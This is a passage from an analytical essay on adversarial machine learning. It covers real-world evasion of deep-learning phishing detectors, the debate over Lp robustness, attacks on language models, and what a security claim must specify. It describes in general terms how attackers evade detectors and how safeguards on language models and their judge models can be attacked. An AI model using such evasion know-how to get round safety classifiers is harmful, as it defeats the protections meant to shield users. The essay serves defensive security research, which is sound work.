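The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 samples were so close to the detector's decision boundary that its classifications were uncertain, and these went to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest by hand and found evasion tricks that had been familiar for decades. Their website, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, provides screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

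This is useful evidence about the cases the company saw, but the selection leaves out the attacks that matter most. An attacker with gradients would aim for a confident wrong answer, as Biggio and Roli advise, and a page that the detector confidently called harmless would not have been among the 9,000. The incident database has a similar gap, because a victim may never learn how an attack worked. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer that they can't yet prove it either way.

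In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. The number of queries was therefore a poor measure of the effort involved, although research papers often use it for that purpose.

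A larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), has since produced similar findings. The researchers collected about 451,000 real phishing sites reported between July 2021 and July 2023, and ran seven detectors that compare a page's logo or layout with those of well-known brands. Performance was 20.7% lower than on the curated datasets normally used in research. They then analysed 6,000 of the failures by hand.

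Many of the pages used simple methods. One replaced Facebook's lower-case logo with the name in capitals in another font. Others had no logo, so a logo detector had nothing to compare, or no login form, which another part of the detection process relied on. These changes are not small perturbations, and some of the designers may not have been trying to fool a neural network.

Ji and colleagues then made their own alterations to logos from 110 popular sites, some visible and some computed against the detectors. Both kinds could seriously weaken logo-based detectors, and alterations made for one detector also worked on others. Phishers could have used the computed alterations but apparently had not needed them. They could come to need them if a defence stopped only the simple tricks.

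The 2026 work on intrusion detection repeats the claim that nobody has concrete evidence of gradient-based evasion in a real intrusion. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds no independent observation.

### The case for studying Lp robustness anyway

Mangal and colleagues report the objections that the Lp threat model is too weak, because real attackers can leave the Lp ball, and too strong, because few attackers control every input value. Some of their arguments in reply are stronger than others.

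They argue first that Lp robustness is a minimum requirement, and compare a network without it to one that recognises dogs by the tennis balls beside them, because both rely on something other than the object in the picture. This is a fair criticism of the network's quality, but Lp robustness is a minimum requirement for security only where the attacker can make changes inside the Lp ball. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, also call Lp robustness meaningful and necessary but not sufficient, though as a judgement rather than a new result.

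A second argument is that an Lp ball gives researchers a precise specification. They can prove that a network's label doesn't change within a distance of 0.5 from an image, but not that it stays the same for every image with the same meaning. They can also apply similar methods to some changes that don't form an Lp ball in pixel space. For example, if an image is rotated by up to 30 degrees, the angle is a single number between −30 and 30, so they can work with the angle instead of the pixels.

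Mangal and colleagues also claim that better Lp robustness can lead to better robustness against other changes, but the evidence is mostly against this. Networks trained under L-infinity do poorly under L1, and Engstrom and colleagues found no protection against rotations and shifts. The methods used for Lp robustness carry over to other changes more reliably than the robustness itself.

They list many benefits for other properties, including easier adaptation to new tasks, better handling of unfamiliar data and decisions that people find easier to interpret. Some later measurements support this. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks keep their labels under much heavier random noise, and Paiton and colleagues found that the perturbations that fool such networks look more like the new class. But ordinary accuracy falls, by an average of between 4 and 14 percentage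 points in Bunzel's comparison.

Finally, they suggest that robust networks can make whole systems safer. They cite safety proofs for machines that steer by camera, in which a more accurate network gives a stronger guarantee, and an observation that networks tend to be more accurate on inputs where they are robust. These findings don't quite establish the conclusion, because the inputs on which a network is robust may simply be the easy ones, and making it robust on the others need not make it more accurate there. A more direct benefit is that a system can try to compute a robustness certificate for each input while it is running, and pass any input without one to a person.

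In his talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini separates three aims that papers tend to mix: general robustness, robustness to the worst possible attack, and robustness to practical attacks. Norm-based scores are well suited to measuring worst cases under stated limits. Carlini asks who the adversary is, and calls for more attacks and defences on practical systems. The Gmail study, which he co-authored, is an example of such work.

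### Text and language models

The effects of lacking a precise specification have become easier to see since researchers in the field turned to language models. Text has no obvious counterpart to a small change in an image's brightness. The number of altered words does not reliably track the change in meaning, since adding one word, "not", to "the treatment is safe" reverses its meaning, while a good paraphrase can replace every word and preserve it.

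Rando and colleagues identify a deeper problem with applying norms to language models. An image classifier has a correct answer for each image, so it makes sense to measure how much an attacker must change an image to cause an error. Developers want a language model to avoid harmful output whatever the input, so there is no natural starting point from which to measure or limit a change. Researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make an attack on an image classifier trivial.

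Success is harder to define too, because whether a piece of text is harmful is partly a matter of opinion. Researchers often use another language model to decide, but that model can make mistakes and may itself be open to attack. If a defence filters its output with the same model, it will get a perfect score, because the filter has already removed everything the model would classify as harmful. Many of the most important systems also change without notice, so nobody can repeat an earlier test on the same version.

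Rando and colleagues report that some researchers say the problems have become harder because they are finally the real ones. Others think preventing a certain behaviour in every context may be simpler than getting every label right. But work on image classifiers had a clear goal and a clear limit on the attacker, and Lp robustness was still largely unsolved after a decade. Rando and colleagues take this as a reason to study some narrow, formal problems alongside the broad ones. Their account supports Mangal and colleagues' argument for precision more than it supports any particular norm.

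### One average, many attempts

Even if the attacker does stay inside the ball, robust accuracy is an average over test inputs, and an attacker may need only one success. Suppose that a network has a robust accuracy of 70%, so that an attack can break 30% of inputs. If the attacker can try n different inputs, chosen independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ

For five tries this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The same network gives very different results as the attacker's situation changes.

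| The attacker's situation | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One random input | 30% |
| Any number of tries with the same input, if the attack finds a perturbation whenever one exists | 30% |
| Five random inputs | 83% |
| Unlimited random inputs, but each failure has a 50% chance of ending in a ban | 46% |
| A copy of the network on which to test many inputs beforehand | Close to 100% |

The 46% comes from solving S = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × S, where S is the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. The attacker either succeeds at once, or fails, escapes the ban and starts again. A ban therefore protects this system more than a moderate gain in robust accuracy would. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about a social media site, which might ban users the first time they upload a forbidden picture.

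An attacker with a copy of the network can test inputs on it and submit only one that works. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the network's error rate was below one in 100 million. An average score close to 100% therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can search like this.

An average can also hide which inputs fail. If a test set has 9,500 harmless files and 500 malicious ones, a detector that misses every malicious file under attack can still have a robust accuracy of 95%. False positives also matter. One phishing detector that Ji and colleagues tested caught 78% of phishing sites but also flagged 93% of legitimate ones.

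### What a security claim has to state

A claim that a system is secure needs more than a norm and a budget. At a minimum it has to cover the following:

- The attacker and the goal. A spammer who wants any advertisement to get through has an easier task than somebody who needs one particular message to arrive. Many attackers benefit from only one kind of error, such as a malicious file that passes as harmless.
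- Access. The claim should say whether the attacker can see the parameters, send queries or only guess. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep something secret, but only if it is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to work out from queries.
- The permitted changes. These should come from what attackers can do. Gilmer and colleagues praise an early spam filter that its designers built to withstand deliberate misspellings, because spammers were using them. It was not robust to everything, but it dealt with a real attack.
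- The number of attempts, and what happens after a failed one.
- The surrounding system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, the first of which are meant to stop large-scale attacks such as repeated queries. Deep learning does most of its work in the last layer, which few events reach, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Extra components can also introduce weaknesses, as Magika did by sending files to the wrong scanner.
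- The cost to the attacker. If each attempt costs $10 and 30% succeed, a success costs about $33. Cutting the rate to 10% raises that to $100, which is enough to deter somebody who earns $50 from each success. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences, and found that only three gave a cost in money. None counted people's time.

Nasr and colleagues report that a well-resourced attacker has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time against the defended version of Magika, which Google has deployed in Gmail. They assume that the attacker doesn't know a small set of secrets, and they aim to make the attack difficult enough that Magika is no longer the system's weakest part. This is much closer to a security claim than a robust accuracy score is. But attackers can change more than 50 bytes, and if they can send five different files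 with independent 20% chances of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%.
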